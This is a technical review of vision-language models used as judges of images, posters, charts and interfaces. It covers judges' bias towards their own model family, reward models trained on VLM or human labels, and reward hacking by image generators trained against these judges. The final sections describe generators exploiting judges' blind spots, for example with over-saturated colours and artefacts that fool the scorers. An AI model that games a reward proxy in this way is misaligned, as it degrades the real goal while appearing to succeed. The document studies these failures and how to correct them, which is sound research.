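Several studies had judges from two companies score images from both companies' generators. In *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the judges answered yes-or-no questions about generated infographics. *VIF-Bench* (2026) tests how well generators follow visual instructions. The table shows how much higher the OpenAI judge scored the images than the Google judge did. Family preference would make this difference larger for OpenAI's images than for Google's.

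| Test | Judges | OpenAI's images | Google's images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IGenBench (percentage points) | GPT-5 Mini minus Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5 | +7 |
| VIF-Bench (points) | GPT-5 minus Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Both tests found a slight effect in the opposite direction. The IGenBench comparison used only 30 infographic briefs, so its two-point gap may be chance. Tang and colleagues argue that Gemini does not favour Google because it gave Google's generators lower scores than the other judges did. This is weak evidence, because Gemini gave all ten generators the lowest scores.

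Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, make a similar argument about driving photographs that AI had edited to add rain or snow. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 65% of Google's rain edits as realistic, against a three-judge average of 87%, and Ruck and colleagues suggest that the model may be self-critical. But Gemini's acceptance rate across all edited images was also about 20 points below the three-judge average, so it seems to have treated Google's edits much like the rest.

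Differences in what judges detect can affect scores far more than family preference does. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), diagrams drawn with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked first when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them (56.5) and last when OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra did (18.3). Astra penalised small errors that Gemini missed, such as arrows that led nowhere.

### Tests on interfaces

The closest evidence on interfaces comes from *FigmaEval*, in which eleven models designed app and web screens in the design program Figma. Two of its three judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the eleven models, and the third, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was closely related to one of them. Professional designers compared the same models' work in pairs without knowing which model had made which design. The judges' scores agreed with the designers on 76.6% of comparisons.

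Some results suggest family preference. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and the unrelated GLM-5.3 Flash both won 46.8% of their comparisons, but the judges gave Fable 79.1% of the available points and GLM 76.6%. A straight line fitted to the five contestants with no relative among the judges shows how scores normally rise with the designers' win rates. All five Anthropic and OpenAI contestants scored 2 to 4 points above that line.

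This evidence is weak. The line depends heavily on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only one of the five that designers clearly disliked, and DeepSeek's contestant scored 2.7 points below it even though a related model was on the panel. All three judges may also share a preference for designs by Anthropic and OpenAI models. The main results average the three judges, so they cannot separate these explanations.

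*UI2Code^N* (2025), which presents a model that writes page code from screenshots, checks for favouritism by comparing its VLM judge's preferences with people's. Both preferred the new model to four competing models, but the judge did so by smaller margins. The paper takes this as a sign that the judge was not biased towards the new model, but random errors in the judge's decisions would also shrink the margins.

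### AI-made and human-made designs

A taste shared by all VLMs would matter most when AI-made designs compete with human ones. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging and other work, and gave them to six image generators. A model judge scored each image separately, without seeing names or award status. Five of the six generators scored below the award winners on average, and all six scored lower on originality, so this judge did not favour AI-made images in general.

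The judge may still have favoured them somewhat. No designers scored the same images, so the judge could have put the award winners ahead by less than designers would. ArtArk was the only generator that beat the award winners, and the benchmark's code is in a repository named ArtArk-AI, so that result especially needs an independent check.

Two other comparisons lean towards AI-made or recreated work, but neither is a good test of design. In the video-editing benchmark discussed under position bias, human-made edits won about 38% of comparisons, averaged over both orders. In *DiffSpot* (2026), three VLMs rated copies of web pages rendered from code as slightly more "real" than the originals, by 0.04 to 0.40 points out of 5. *DiffSpot* measured realness rather than quality, and neither result shows what designers would have preferred.

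Hiding the names may not fully blind a judge. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-made portrait in the test, but also called 22.7% of real photographs AI-made. This result doesn't establish whether models can recognise AI-made layouts as well, or pick out their own.

### An experiment that would settle it

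No published study appears to have had the same VLMs both make and judge web pages while designers independently judged the pages' quality. Such a study could have eight models, at least two from each company, build a page for each of the same 100 briefs. Professional designers would also build one page per brief. Each model would then choose between every AI-made page and the human-made page for the same brief, in both orders, using screenshots without names. A panel of designers would judge the same pairs.

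If all the models chose AI-made pages more often than the designers did, that would suggest a shared preference for such pages. Extra wins for a judge's own pages would indicate self-preference, and extra wins for pages by other models in its family would indicate family preference. With eight models, judging 100 briefs in both orders gives 200 verdicts for each combination of generator and judge. Based on Żatuchin's estimates for text, this design has an 86% chance of detecting a 5-point self-preference. Five models would need about 3,000 verdicts per combination for the same chance, so adding models helps more than adding briefs.

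Two variations could help find the cause. Showing the judges the code as well as the screenshot would test whether familiar code raises the score. Rebuilding every page with the same fonts, colours and components would test whether the preference depends on style. In a similar test on text by Chen and colleagues, the excess win rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when another model rewrote both sides' answers in one style.

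### Panels of judges and panels of designers

The usual remedy is to combine judges from several families. Koyama and colleagues built such a panel, Pomms, by choosing and weighting models to match human ratings of captions. GPT-4o alone had a self-preference value of 1.08. A panel of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 had a higher value, 1.31, but a panel of five models had only 0.15. The five-model panel matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o on one dataset (Kendall's tau of 0.564 against 0.561) and slightly worse on another (0.590 against 0.615).

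Part of this improvement comes from averaging, because Philautia-Eval measures how far a judge departs from the other judges, and an average of several judges usually departs less than one judge does. A panel can cancel biases that differ between its members, but it keeps any that they share.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found that VLM judges from two families passed many of the same wrong images, and that using a larger judge did not solve the problem. Adding a weak judge can also do harm. In *When the Judge Acts*, keeping only the choices that a small judge and a weaker one agreed on preserved wrong choices.

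Another option is to exclude each judge from scoring models in its own family. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of text, found that each of three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did, and it reports results with the related judge left out. Because judges differ in strictness, evaluators who do this should first put the judges' scores on a common scale. Otherwise, leaving out a strict judge would raise its family's scores even if that judge were unbiased.

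A benchmark can still be valid when its judge comes from the same company as a model it tests. *Screen2Bench* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to compare Claude models' copies of web applications. If the same model built both copies, any family preference should largely cancel. The risk is greater when only one of the models being compared is related to the judge. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro both to write the checklist for each image and to answer it, so the judge influences the criteria as well as the score. It still ranked OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 first, with 88.8%, ahead of Google's Nano Banana Pro, with 85.1%. Any preference for Google's model was therefore too weak to put it first, but may still have raised its score.

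An independent panel of designers provides a reference independent of the models' shared taste and can show how much a difference in scores matters. In FigmaEval, the judges put Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra (86.7% against 85.7%), but designers chose Opus's work in 78.0% of its comparisons and Astra's in 68.3%. The published win rates imply about 216 comparisons per model, which gives each rate a standard error of roughly 3 points. The designers' votes therefore separate Opus from Astra fairly well but cannot reliably order the five models with win rates between 46.8% and 49.5%.

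## Reward models trained for design

A panel of designers cannot score the thousands of images that a generator produces during training, so researchers train reward models to predict people's preferences. Most public reward models were trained on general image preferences and do badly on posters. Newer ones built for posters or charts match people's preferences much more often. PosterReward, which Lai and colleagues published in April 2026, is a well-documented example, but it was trained on other VLMs' judgments of posters.

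### Why general scorers transfer poorly

HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3, the largest public set of image preferences at the time. Design makes up 9.9% of HPDv3, compared with 29.4% for characters, 18.9% for architecture and 18.2% for art. A scorer trained on these pairs mostly learns why people prefer one portrait or building to another, because it has few examples in which a misspelled headline or a crowded layout decided the choice. *GDB-Reward* (Deganutti, Mehta et al., 2026) makes the same criticism of HPSv2 and PickScore, arguing that they respond to the overall appearance of an image and overlook typography and layout.

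Lai and colleagues trained one model on several datasets to test the effect of the data. After training on 100,000 pairs from HPDv3, the model agreed with people on 75.8% of general image pairs, 57.0% of the poster pairs in their Basic test set and 34.1% of those in the Advanced set, where the posters are better and closer in quality. Adding 70,000 poster pairs to the training data raised these figures to 77.1%, 83.9% and 85.0%.

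Ignoring typography and layout cannot fully explain a result of 34.1%, because a scorer that did so would still be right about half the time on pairs where those features decided people's preference. To do much worse than chance, it must reward something that people dislike. That could be fake small print, since when the researchers trained an image generator with HPSv3 as the reward, the generator filled posters with illegible text that looked like film credits. HPSv3 was right on 41.2% of the Advanced pairs, so it may have favoured such text there too, though nobody has checked. Not every general scorer does worse than chance on designs, since HPSv2.1 did slightly better in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

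### How VLMs labelled the posters

PosterReward's training set began with far more posters than people could have compared. The selection had three steps:

1. Seedream 3.0 made about 800,000 film posters, six for each prompt. HPSv3 scored them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked posters for the same prompt six times. Lai and colleagues kept the sets with the most consistent rankings, then the pairs whose order was the same in at least five of the six rankings. This left 164,000 pairs.
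2. For other kinds of poster, they used Qwen-Image-Lightning and kept the 36,000 pairs that looked least alike to two image-comparison networks. They added 108,000 pairs of posters from Seedream 4.0.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V, an open-weight model, judged each remaining pair in both orders. Each of the six verdicts could be a preference, a tie or a rejection of both posters.

Four human experts then checked 1,000 of the labels. A label counted as right if at least three experts agreed with it and wrong if at least three disagreed.

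| Rule for keeping a pair | Pairs kept | Label right | Label wrong | Experts divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six verdicts agree | 20,000 | 87.2% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| At least five agree, the sixth may be a tie | 33,000 | 85.0% | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| At least five agree, the sixth may be a tie or a conflict | 70,000 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

The researchers chose the loosest rule because it gave them the most data. Each row includes the pairs in the row above, so the figures also show how accurate the 37,000 pairs added by the loosest rule were. About (70 × 78.6 − 33 × 85.0)/37 = 73% of their labels were right, and about 15% were wrong. The added pairs make up more than half of the training set. In each added pair, one model disagreed with the majority in one poster order and agreed with it in the other. The model may have changed its verdict because the posters swapped places, or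 only because it answered a second time.

When combined with the HPDv3 data, the larger set of pairs raised accuracy somewhat, from 80.8% to 83.9% on Basic and from 84.5% to 85.0% on Advanced. That is about 16 more correct pairs out of 517 on Basic and about 6 more out of 1,223 on Advanced.

### Architecture and training

PosterReward assesses five aspects of a poster: basic image quality, artefacts of AI generation, text accuracy, fidelity to the prompt and aesthetic value. Layout is not a separate category, but the analysis prompt mentions alignment and spacing under text accuracy, and composition under both prompt fidelity and aesthetic value.

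The full model has two modules, both built from Qwen3-VL-8B. The analysis module, a fine-tuned version, writes a critique covering the five aspects. The scoring module, which adds a scoring head, then reads the image, the prompt and the critique, and outputs one number.

PosterReward has two simpler variants. PosterReward-Lite skips the slow critique step and scores the poster directly. PosterReward-Pairwise takes two posters, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the first is better, and then generates an explanation. The answer comes first because the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" serve as the score, and reasoning beforehand can distort them. Users can also save time by stopping the output after the first word.

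Training has four stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 246,000 critiques of single posters and 160,000 explanations of why one poster beats another. For the explanations, it receives the preferred answer in advance. Qwen3-VL-8B learns from both kinds of text.
2. The resulting model writes three responses to each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picks the best one for further training. If the model chose the wrong poster, Gemini 2.5 Pro's original response replaces its own. This stage produces PosterReward-Pairwise and the first version of the analysis module.
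3. The analysis module writes critiques for the preference pairs, and the scoring module learns from them with the Bradley-Terry penalty. The data consists of the 70,000 poster pairs and 100,000 human-labelled pairs from HPDv3.
4. GRPO trains the analysis module while the scoring module stays fixed. For a preferred poster the reward is the score, $r$, and for a rejected poster it is $-r$. Critiques that raise the scores of good posters and lower those of bad ones become more likely.

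The last stage rewards critiques for their effect on the score, whether or not they describe the poster correctly. A vague but enthusiastic critique of a good poster could receive a higher reward than an accurate one that mentions a small flaw. The critiques therefore may not reliably explain why a poster received its score, even if they make the score more accurate.

Most of the improvement came from the poster pairs, which raised accuracy from 34.1% to 85.0% on Advanced. Adding critiques to PosterReward-Lite had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy from 83.9% to 85.7% on Basic and from 85.0% to 85.8% on Advanced. GRPO then added 1.0 point on Basic (about five pairs) and 0.2 points on Advanced (about two pairs).

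### Accuracy on human-labelled posters

The test pairs are the ones Lai and colleagues used to measure position bias. The results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PosterReward-Pairwise are averages over both orders of the posters in each pair, and the other judges score each poster separately.

| Judge | Basic | Advanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| PickScore | 66.7% | 44.1% |
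| HPSv2 | 70.8% | 43.7% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| HPSv3 | 72.9% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| PosterReward-Pairwise | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| PosterReward-Lite | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| PosterReward | 86.7% | 86.0% |

PosterReward outperforms the general reward models by a wide margin but GPT-5 only slightly. Its 1.3-point lead over GPT-5 on Basic could easily be chance. The 3.1-point lead on Advanced is more convincing, though the posters in that set come from the same three generators as the training data. The Basic posters come from other generators, so that result is better evidence that PosterReward works on unfamiliar posters. PosterReward is also more practical than GPT-5 for reinforcement learning because it is a fairly small model and scores each poster separately.

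The accuracy figures also leave out about 18% of the original Advanced pairs, because the annotators were divided on them. If PosterReward did no better than chance on those, its accuracy on all the original pairs would be about 0.82 × 86 + 0.18 × 50 = 80%.

Lai and colleagues also used PosterReward to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In a user study, people preferred the result overall to the original generator and to versions trained with HPSv3, UnifiedReward or a text-recognition program. The text-recognition reward produced more readable characters, but the lettering was less attractive and fitted the image less well. The user study is better evidence of improvement than a higher PosterReward score would be, because people judged the results. The ranking of 13 generators is weaker evidence of their quality because it depends on PosterReward's own scores.

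### The circularity argument

An obvious objection to PosterReward is that its poster labels come from the same kind of model whose judgment is in doubt. The argument runs as follows:

1. VLMs chose the preferred poster in all 70,000 training pairs.
2. VLMs from different companies share some blind spots, meaning faults that they all overlook or tastes that people do not share.
3. A reward model trained to reproduce their verdicts will learn the same errors, unless other data corrects them.
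4. Filtering for consensus cannot remove an error that every model makes. It does remove pairs on which the models disagree, including those where only one model noticed a fault.
5. The reward model therefore inherits the shared blind spots and gets little practice on difficult pairs.

The first premise is true. The human-labelled HPDv3 data does little to correct errors about posters because little of it concerns design. VLMs also wrote the critiques and explanations used to train the analysis module.

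Other studies support the second premise. In one, judges from two model families passed many of the same wrong images. The experts' check of PosterReward's labels gives a rough idea of how often unanimous VLMs are wrong. When all six VLM verdicts agreed and the experts had a clear opinion, the label was wrong in 4.6/(87.2 + 4.6) = 5.0% of cases. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, $0.2^3/(0.2^3 + 0.8^3) = 1.5\%$ of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. But if each were right 73% of the time, independent errors would give about 5%, so we can't tell from this check how many of the errors come from a shared cause.

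Premise 3 covers two different problems. If no VLM detects uneven spacing, the labels will depend on other features, and the reward model will learn to ignore spacing. If all the VLMs rate crowded, glossy posters higher than people do, the labels will consistently favour those posters, and the reward model will learn the wrong preference. The second problem is worse for a generator, because training will push it towards such posters.

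About 308,000 pairs remained after the first two selection steps, but only 70,000 entered the training set. Some of the discarded pairs probably contained two equally good posters or two bad ones, so not all of them were difficult comparisons. But earlier steps had already favoured film posters with a stable ranking and other posters that looked very different, so the training set probably has few difficult comparisons.

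PosterReward agrees with people on pairs that VLMs did not label. This is the main evidence that it has not merely copied a taste peculiar to VLMs, and it is good evidence. PosterReward also agrees with people more often than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do, two of the three models that labelled its training data. A reward model can outperform the models that labelled its data because combining several verdicts removes some of their random errors and position bias.

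The reply is weaker on blind spots, because a rare fault has little effect on average accuracy. Suppose uneven spacing decides 10% of the test pairs, and a judge that cannot detect it guesses on those pairs. If the judge is right on 90% of the others, it would score 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 90 = 86%, the same as PosterReward on Advanced. The test sets also exclude pairs that divided the annotators, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on close calls.

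A more precise test would use pairs of posters that differ only in one known fault, as in the web-page tests described earlier. Training a copy of the model on human labels for the same posters would show how much the source of the labels matters. Lai and colleagues report neither experiment.

### A chart judge trained on human ratings

VisJudge uses newly collected human ratings, a more expensive approach. For *VisJudge-Bench*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web. Three crowd workers rated each one from 1 to 5 on six qualities: faithful presentation of the data, readability, insight, style, composition and colour. A program flagged disagreements and proposed corrections, and three people with experience in visualisation reviewed the results. Despite this review, the ratings came from crowd workers and may not match those of professional designers.

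The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight VLMs on 2,163 of the charts and tested them on 648 others. GRPO rewarded each predicted score by its distance from the human score,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\text{predicted} - \text{human}|}{0.5}\right),$$

so an exact match earned 1, an error of half a point 0.37 and an error of one point 0.14. A small extra reward encouraged the right output format.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average error (points) | Mean squared error |
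| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.341 | 0.847 | 1.045 |
| GPT-5 | 0.428 | 0.553 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4o | 0.482 | 0.610 | 0.577 |
| VisJudge (fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.286 |

Fine-tuning doubled the Qwen model's correlation and halved its average error. It also raised the other three models' correlations to between 0.605 and 0.660, so the gain does not depend on one base model. VisJudge's correlation was lower on dashboards (0.375) than on single charts (0.577).

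Part of the fall in error came simply from learning the human scale. Before training, the Qwen model's scores averaged 3.89, while the human scores averaged 3.13. A judge with correlation $r$ cannot have a mean squared error below $(1-r^2)V$, where $V$ is the variance of the human scores. VisJudge's results therefore imply that

$$V \le \frac{0.286}{1 - 0.687^2} \approx 0.54.$$

A program that gave every chart the average human score would have a mean squared error of $V$, which is lower than GPT-4o's 0.577. The correlation is therefore a better measure of what VisJudge learned about quality.

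Xie and colleagues then used VisJudge to give feedback to a program that writes and revises charts. Across seven language models, its feedback raised the charts' average score by 6.1 points out of 100, while feedback from the untrained Qwen model lowered it by 2.4. However, the scores came from GPT-4o, which agreed with people less than VisJudge did. A test on charts made by real users produced smaller gains. With VisJudge, a recommendation system's first suggestion matched the user's whole chart 39.4% of the time, up from 36.9% without it. For the design choices alone, the match rate rose from 48.7% to 48.8%.

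### Adding specialist reports

A developer can give a VLM measurements from other programs instead of training it to notice everything. *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, a 2026 workshop paper by Do, Yoon and colleagues, describes one such system, called AutoRater. For a generated image, the VLM receives a list of detected objects, a description of the image's aesthetics, the proportion of the picture with visible artefacts, and a quality score from Q-SiT. For an edited photograph, two more programs measure how much the face and the whole picture have changed.

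The reports helped most with scoring single images. On AIGIQA-30K, a set of human-rated generated images, they raised GPT-4o's correlation with the ratings from 0.723 to 0.805. When GPT-4o chose between two generated images, they raised its accuracy only from 57.7% to 58.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on pairs of edited photographs fell from 78.2% to 74.6% with the reports. Do and colleagues suggest that the reports are less useful for comparisons because each one describes a single image. In one example, a face-matching report corrected GPT-4o's verdict, but adding the other reports made it wrong again.

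Training the judge to use the reports worked better. The researchers took 55,000 human-labeled examples from existing datasets and had a larger VLM write an explanation for each label. Training on these examples raised InternVL3-8B's correlation on AIGIQA-30K from 0.724 to 0.853, while training without the reports raised it to 0.767. HPSv3 reached 0.782 after training on more than a million comparisons, but the new judge had an advantage because its 55,000 examples include the training portion of AIGIQA-30K. On pairs of generated images, HPSv3 still scored higher, 66.8% to 60.5%.

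None of these tests covers graphic design, where useful reports might measure spelling, contrast and alignment. Deganutti and colleagues use measurements of this kind directly as a reward, without collecting new preferences. Their reward, GDB-Reward, is a weighted average of eight scores, including text accuracy, the distance between the requested and actual colours, the number of elements, similarity to a reference design, and two general scorers, ImageReward and NIMA.

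The researchers used this reward to train a language model to write prompts for an unchanged image generator. With FLUX.2-dev, the colour score rose from 0.462 to 0.578 and the element-count score from 0.591 to 0.731, while text accuracy stayed at 0.87. These scores were part of the reward, so the gains do not show that designers would prefer the results. The reward also counts elements without checking their positions, and it averages its scores, so a good colour match can offset a misspelled word. It is most useful for reproducing a known design.

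### The number and source of labels

For the Visual Aesthetic Benchmark, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 2,000 expert-labelled examples. This is probably Kallisti-35B-A3B, a model released by BakeLab, the group behind the benchmark. It performed almost as well as a much larger open-weight model, but it is probably still far behind the experts, since even the best frontier model was. Its value for judging layouts is unknown because the benchmark does not cover them.

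| Judge | New training labels | Source of the labels | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PosterReward-Lite | 70,000 poster pairs | Three VLMs | Accuracy from 57.0% to 83.9% on Basic and from 34.1% to 85.0% on Advanced |
| VisJudge | 2,163 charts | Crowd workers, with expert review | Correlation from 0.341 to 0.687 |
| AutoRater, fine-tuned | 55,000 images and edits | Existing human labels, with explanations by a VLM | Correlation from 0.724 to 0.853 on AIGIQA-30K |
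| Feng and colleagues' model | 2,000 examples | Experts in the visual arts | Accuracy close to that of a model eleven times larger |

The gains were measured on different scales and different material, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that the relevance of the labels matters more than their number. HPSv3 was trained on more than a million human comparisons and still did worse than chance on the Advanced posters, while about 2,000 charts were enough to double a small model's correlation. The benefit of adding data can also shrink quickly. In a separate VisJudge experiment, increasing the training data from 500 to 1,000 charts produced 42% of the total gain in correlation.

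However, human labels do not guarantee a large improvement. The small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on designers' votes reached only 61% accuracy, and models fitted to individual designers were less than three points more accurate than a model fitted to all of them. The designers often disagreed about closely matched designs, which left less for any model to learn. PosterReward's accuracy is much higher partly because its posters differed more clearly and pairs without a consensus were removed.

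Cost is the strongest argument for VLM labels. The 21,600 designer votes in TASTE cost roughly $13,000, or about 60 cents each. At that rate, five votes on each of PosterReward's 70,000 pairs would cost about $210,000. It would be cheaper to let VLMs label the clear cases and pay designers to judge a sample of the pairs on which the VLMs disagree. Designers would also need to check some unanimous pairs, because an error that all the VLMs share would not show up as a disagreement. An and colleagues similarly combined human and VLM labels in AesEval-Bench's training set, using a few human answers to guide the VLMs.

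## What happens when image generators are trained against a judge

A reward model can be accurate on a benchmark and still be a bad training target, because benchmarks measure accuracy on images collected in advance. Once the reward model guides training, the generator starts to produce different images and moves towards whatever scores highly, whether or not the score is deserved.

### What reward hacking is

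Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect substitute for a goal in a way that worsens performance on the real goal. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true quality of image $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the judge's score. Training raises the average of $\tilde r$. If the average of $r^*$ falls at the same time, the generator is hacking the reward. The term also covers milder cases in which $r^*$ stops rising.

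A judge's score can track actual quality well on ordinary images but diverge from it on unusual ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. For example, a judge may have learned from thousands of comparisons that people like vivid colours, but have seen too few garish pictures to learn when colours become too vivid. People can deliberately craft images to fool a judge, but reward hacking doesn't require intent, because ordinary training finds the judge's weaknesses by trial and error.

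### Picking the best of n

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that the judge's scores and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.55, about the level that frontier models reached against designers' average ratings of web pages. The highest of 16 independent scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected true quality of that image is 0.55 × 1.77 = 0.97 standard deviations above average.

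Now suppose that 1% of the outputs have a flaw that the judge mistakes for excellence. It scores them above all ordinary images, although their true quality is −2. The judge will pick a flawed image whenever there is one among the $n$, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. If $m_n$ is the average highest score among $n$ ordinary images, the expected true quality of the winner is

$$0.99^n \times 0.55\,m_n - 2\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

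| Images generated ($n$) | Gain if none is flawed | Chance of at least one flawed image | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.57 | 4% | +0.47 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 15% | +0.53 |
| 64 | 1.29 | 47% | −0.27 |
| 256 | 1.56 | 92% | −1.73 |

When the judge stays the same and only the amount of selection changes, the result is best at about 10 images and becomes a loss just below 50.

The problem is easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy test of several hundred pairs. A judge with a correlation of 0.55 puts about 68.5% of random pairs in the right order. When the flawed images are included, about 2% of pairs contain one, and accuracy drops to about 67.2%.

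The example assumes that the images are independent, that the flaw is equally common for every prompt and equally serious each time, and that the judge always overrates images with the flaw. It also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution even at the extremes. Real flaws vary, and a judge may overrate some of them only slightly, so real results would probably decline more gradually.

### From selection to training

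Best-of-$n$ leaves the generator unchanged, so the share of flawed images it produces stays at 1%. Reinforcement learning can raise that share. With GRPO groups of 24 images, about 21% of groups will contain a flawed image at the start, and that image will have the highest advantage in its group. Training then makes similar images more common, so more of them are rewarded in the next round.

Researchers first measured this decline on language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model as the true goal, called the gold reward, and optimised text against another. The gold score rose and then fell with both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. Measured against distance from the original model, both the rise and the fall were slower with reinforcement learning.

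More training data for the judge postpones the decline, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons that the judge learned from and $K$ is how far the model may move from its starting point. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$ (up to a constant), moving further brings no benefit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only 41%.

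In a recent experiment with images, adding human votes also brought slow gains. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the generator FLUX.2-dev with judges that had learned from different numbers of votes. The trained generator beat the original in 53.7% of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with about 5.6 million.

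### Janus-Pro trained on one reward at a time

The most detailed comparison of rewards is the study by Hong and colleagues from January 2026. They trained Janus-Pro, an open-weight model that both reads and generates images, for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards:

- HPS, a CLIP-based scorer trained on human preferences.
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
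- ORM, a fine-tuned VLM that judges whether the image matches the prompt.
- HPS and GDino together.

The researchers also tracked scores that were not part of the reward during each run. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose while the scores for matching the prompt fell, and the run's metrics collapsed shortly after 1,200 steps. With GDino or ORM, the reward rose steadily, but the scores for human preference, aesthetics and technical quality fell. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains. Scores from PickScore, UnifiedReward and a third general scorer did not rise consistently under any reward.

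The images changed in ways that fit these scores. Training with HPS produced over-saturated colours and striking backgrounds, and adding GDino did not stop this. GDino and ORM led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward, including the combination, also produced distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues scored 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artefacts. For each pair, a reward got one point if it scored the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

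| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
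| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The existing rewards scored between 39% and 68%, but for different reasons. GDino was right on 78% of the pairs it did not tie, so it is mostly insensitive to artefacts, and training on it does little to discourage them. MANIQA scored the flawed image higher in 122 of 202 pairs, which is too many to be chance, so training on it could make artefacts more common even if the generator started with few.

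### A reward against artefacts

Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward, the score described earlier, which is obtained by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B a yes-or-no question about artefacts. The VLM stays unchanged, and only the wording of the question is tuned, on about 200 labelled images. A program collects the images that the VLM misjudges with the current question, uses a language model to explain the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the best versions for the next round. One resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

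ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy is well above the other rewards', although this figure would be inflated if the test pairs overlap with the images used for tuning. Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training run. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4o gave the larger Janus-Pro model, which has seven billion parameters. T2I-R1 is an earlier method that combines HPS, GDino, ORM and a question-answering model.

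| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.55 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

By these scores, training on HPS alone is a clear case of reward hacking, since it raised the aesthetic score by 0.10 but lowered realism by 0.07. ArtifactReward raised realism in all five set-ups. It lowered the aesthetic score by 0.07 to 0.09 when the reward included HPS and hardly changed it otherwise. This supports Hong and colleagues' explanation that part of the earlier aesthetic gain came from exaggerated colour.

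The scores come from a VLM, GPT-4o, so they measure its preferences rather than people's. On another benchmark, the gains were smaller, and adding ArtifactReward slightly lowered the perceived-quality score of the larger model trained on HPS and GDino. ArtifactReward also addresses only artefacts, and a poster without them can still have a crowded layout or a weak headline. The reward gets one pair in five wrong, and a generator could exploit those errors.

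### A penalty for drifting from the original model

The most common remedy discourages the generator from moving far from its starting point. Training then maximises

$$\tilde r - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the current generator's distribution of images, $\pi_\theta$, differs from the original's, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Many generators turn noise into a picture in steps and predict a direction of change at each one. For these, the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the two generators' predictions.

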